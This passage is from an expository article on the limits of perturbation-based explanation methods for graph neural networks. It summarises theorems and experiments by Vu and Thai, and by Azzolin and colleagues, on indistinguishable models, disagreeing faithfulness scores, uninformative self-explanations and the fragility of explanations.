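| What the analyst can change | What the analyst cannot reliably find | How the two models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Node features | The path that carries the information | The value travels through node 2 or node 4 |
| Edges, by deletion | All the nodes that contribute | Node 3 sends messages or is silent |
| Both | Where the model stores information over time | Node 1 or node 3 keeps the record |

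The second theorem uses a chain, 3–2–1. One model outputs at node 1 the larger of the values at nodes 2 and 3, and the other outputs the value at node 2. If node 2 has the value 9 and node 3 has 4, both models output 9. Both still output 9 if the edge between 2 and 3 is deleted, and both output 0 if the edge between 1 and 2 is deleted. Their outputs would differ if node 3's value were raised to 12, but the features are fixed in this theorem.

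The third theorem uses the same chain, and the task is to report the largest value node 3 has had. Suppose node 3 has 8 at the first time step and 5 at the second. In one model, node 1 receives 8, stores it, then receives 5 and outputs the larger number. In the other, node 3 stores the 8 and sends it again at the second step. Both models output 8, and deleting either edge reduces the output to 0 in both.

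This works because deleting an edge from a fixed graph removes it at every time step. If an analyst could cut the edge between nodes 2 and 3 at the second step only, the first model would still output 8 from node 1's memory, and the second model would output 0. Vu and Thai suggest making this kind of change. Methods that remove single events from a stream already make changes at one point in time.

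All three theorems apply only to feature values up to a bound K, which depends on the blocking constants. In the square, a constant of 100 would not block a value of 150. But for any K, one can construct a pair of models with larger constants. Vu and Thai consider the bound realistic because training can produce large constants and methods such as LIME give little weight to large changes.

The paper also extends the first two theorems to ordinary GNNs, including GCN and GAT, by removing the memory. But the models in the proof use different constants at different nodes, whereas a GCN applies the same parameters everywhere. If nodes 2 and 4 have identical features and positions, a GCN must send the same message from both. The construction therefore needs each node to have an identifier that the analyst can't change. It fits a road network, where each node is always the same road, better than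 a molecule with two identical atoms.

### A ring of six nodes and two traffic forecasts

Vu and Thai also tested GNNExplainer on a ring of six nodes with one active node. A two-layer GNN has to pass the activation to the nodes two steps away. For each of those nodes, the correct explanation is the two edges along the shorter route from the active node, because the longer route has four edges and two layers can't pass the activation that far.

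| Method | Correct edges found | Wrong edges included |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edge removal | 100% | 0% |
| GNNExplainer, changing node features | 100% | 50% |
| GNNExplainer, changing features and edges | 50% | 25% |

In a test with two correct edges and four wrong ones, GNNExplainer selected both correct edges and two wrong ones when it changed only features. When it also changed edges, it selected one correct edge and one wrong edge on average. Simple edge removal, which selects edges by how much removing them changes the prediction, made no mistakes.

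The failure with features alone is consistent with the first theorem, but the failure with both must have another cause. GNNExplainer could have used the same deletions that identified the right edges, so the problem is in how it searches or combines its masks. A simple method like occlusion can therefore beat an elaborate one when only one route carries the activation, though it would do much worse if two routes could.

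Vu and Thai used traffic data from Shenzhen and Los Angeles to show that differences in memory can arise in trained networks. For each city, they combined separately trained layers into two models that forecast traffic speeds and always give identical outputs. The information stored by the two models differed in how many roads contributed to it and in the range of its values. Because Vu and Thai built the models to agree, the experiment shows that such pairs can exist with trained layers, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

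### Does an explanation have to describe the inside of a model?

Vu and Thai define the correct explanation as a diagram of which nodes' messages depend on which others. By that standard, a method fails if it can't distinguish the two models on the square. But if the question is which features the output depends on, a score of 7 for node 3 and 0 for the others is correct for both models.

The path matters if a connection might disappear, because the models give different outputs once it does. An analyst can detect this difference by deleting edges, without access to the inside of the model. The models in the second theorem also give different outputs when node 3 has the larger value. The two theorems show that testing one kind of change can fail to reveal how a model responds to another.

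The third theorem is different because its models agree for every set of feature values up to K and every set of deleted edges. Which node stores the past matters to an engineer who wants to reset one node's memory and to anyone who expects a link to fail for part of the time, but not to someone who only wants to know which roads affect a forecast. For the engineer, the obvious solution is to inspect the model's internal values.

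Explanations can even fail to describe how outputs depend on inputs. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) consider explanations that consist of the smallest part of a graph that receives the same label as the whole. They compare the rule "the graph has at least one edge" with the rule "every node has at least one edge". When both rules accept a graph, any single edge is a smallest explanation for either rule. When both reject it, any single node is a smallest explanation. The explanations are therefore identical wherever the rules agree, even though only the first rule accepts a graph with one edge and an isolated third node.

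Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues analysed self-explainable GNNs, which select a subgraph and then predict from it. They proved that several common training objectives for these models favour the smallest explanations, if the model is perfectly accurate and either fully selects or fully excludes each part of the graph. GNNExplainer also looks for a small subgraph that preserves the prediction, so it is open to a similar ambiguity.

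A stricter definition requires that the label also stay the same whichever missing parts one adds back. For a triangle, one edge still explains the first rule. Explaining the second rule now takes two edges, because with only one, adding back the third node without its edges would leave it isolated. The two rules therefore have different explanations, but such explanations are generally intractable to find and can be very large. For tasks that depend only on whether a pattern is present, such as detecting a nitro group, the smallest explanation already meets the stricter definition.

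### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Different changes to the input can reveal different things, so faithfulness scores based on them can disagree. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models and graphs, an explanation can do well on one faithfulness score and as badly as possible on another. They therefore argue that a company such as a bank should certify its explanations as faithful only if it discloses how it altered the inputs.

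The experimental example uses three models that produce their own explanations. With one set of alterations, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT scored 78. With a different set, the order changed, with GSAT at 84 and LECI at 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the proof supports the claim more strongly than this comparison does.

Deletion fidelity can give an explanation that contains every edge the same score as one that contains only the right edge. Suppose a one-layer GNN classifies the first node of a long chain. Only the edge to the second node can affect the prediction, so deleting that edge has exactly the same effect as deleting every edge in the chain. Robust deletion fidelity, which removes each edge of the explanation with a fixed probability, has the same problem because the important edge is equally likely to be removed in both cases.

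Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges from the explanation. They base this number on the average graph size in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on the explanation being tested. If they delete one edge, the chance that it is the important one is 1/2 in an explanation with two edges and 1/10 in one with ten. They tested this on GSAT, keeping either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. With the larger explanations, robust deletion fidelity rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

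An explanation with a perfect faithfulness score can also be useless. An explanation is strictly faithful if the output changes when anything inside it is removed, but not when anything outside it is. In an ordinary GNN that gives different vectors to different neighbourhoods, as GIN can, removing even an unimportant edge changes the output a little. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that the only strictly faithful explanation for such a GNN is the node's whole receptive field or, for a graph-level prediction, the whole graph. That explanation would be the same whatever the model had learned. In practice, users accept small changes in the output in exchange for a smaller explanation, and have to decide how much change to allow.

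This proof doesn't cover self-explainable GNNs, because they can in principle ignore everything outside the selected subgraph.

### Explanations unrelated to the decision

A different weakness of self-explainable GNNs is that their explanations can leave out the nodes that determine the label. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of red and blue nodes, where the label depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which carry no information about the label. The part of the model that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The part that makes the prediction then infers the label from the selected node's colour. The prediction is always right, but the explanation never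 includes any red or blue nodes.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues proved that such solutions can achieve the lowest possible training objective for five self-explainable designs, including GSAT. They also trained models to produce uninformative explanations and checked how often standard faithfulness tests rejected them. Each test could try up to 50 altered versions of a graph. The table shows the percentage rejected for GSAT, where a higher percentage means a better test.

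| Data | Ordinary sufficiency | Robust sufficiency | Ordinary deletion | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 11 | 15 | 49 |
| MUTAG molecules | 21 | 70 | 5 | 94 |
| Handwritten digits | 65 | 99 | 38 | 100 |
| Sentences | 51 | 14 | 19 | 62 |

The colour example shows why the standard tests fail. Robust sufficiency deletes edges, but the label depends only on the number of nodes of each colour. Ordinary sufficiency keeps only the selected node. If that node is green, no red or blue nodes remain, so the model selects green again and the prediction doesn't change.

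The new test samples many graphs between the explanation and the full graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction. Some of these graphs contain more blue nodes than red, which shows that the green node is irrelevant. The test can wrongly reject a good explanation if the model responds oddly to an unfamiliar graph. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation. The test also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that includes everything important.

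A model can also give uninformative explanations without being deliberately trained to. SMGNN, a model tuned to give small explanations, was 98.9% accurate on the colour task, and some of its explanations highlighted only green and violet nodes. On handwritten digits, it highlighted background pixels, whereas GSAT correctly highlighted the digit, and the new test rejected only 2.4% of GSAT's explanations.

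These failures concern explanations that a model produces as part of its prediction. A perturbation method applied to the same model from outside could still show that the colours matter, since removing enough nodes of the more common colour changes the output when both colours are present. But the results do cast doubt on using a single perturbation test to approve an explanation.

### Small changes to the graph

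An explanation that passes such tests may still change greatly when the graph changes slightly. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* tested several perturbation methods and found that altering two edges could change up to 70% of the edges in an explanation while the model's prediction stayed correct. The original explanatory edges remained in the graph, so the methods could still have selected them.

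The changes were chosen deliberately, so the figure does not estimate the effect of random errors in the data. The result matters most where someone has a motive to influence the explanation, for example when investigators use it to decide which accounts in a social network to examine next.

An explanation can change without becoming wrong. If a molecule has two interchangeable nitro groups, a minor change elsewhere in the molecule could make a mask method switch from one group to the other, and either explanation would preserve the prediction.
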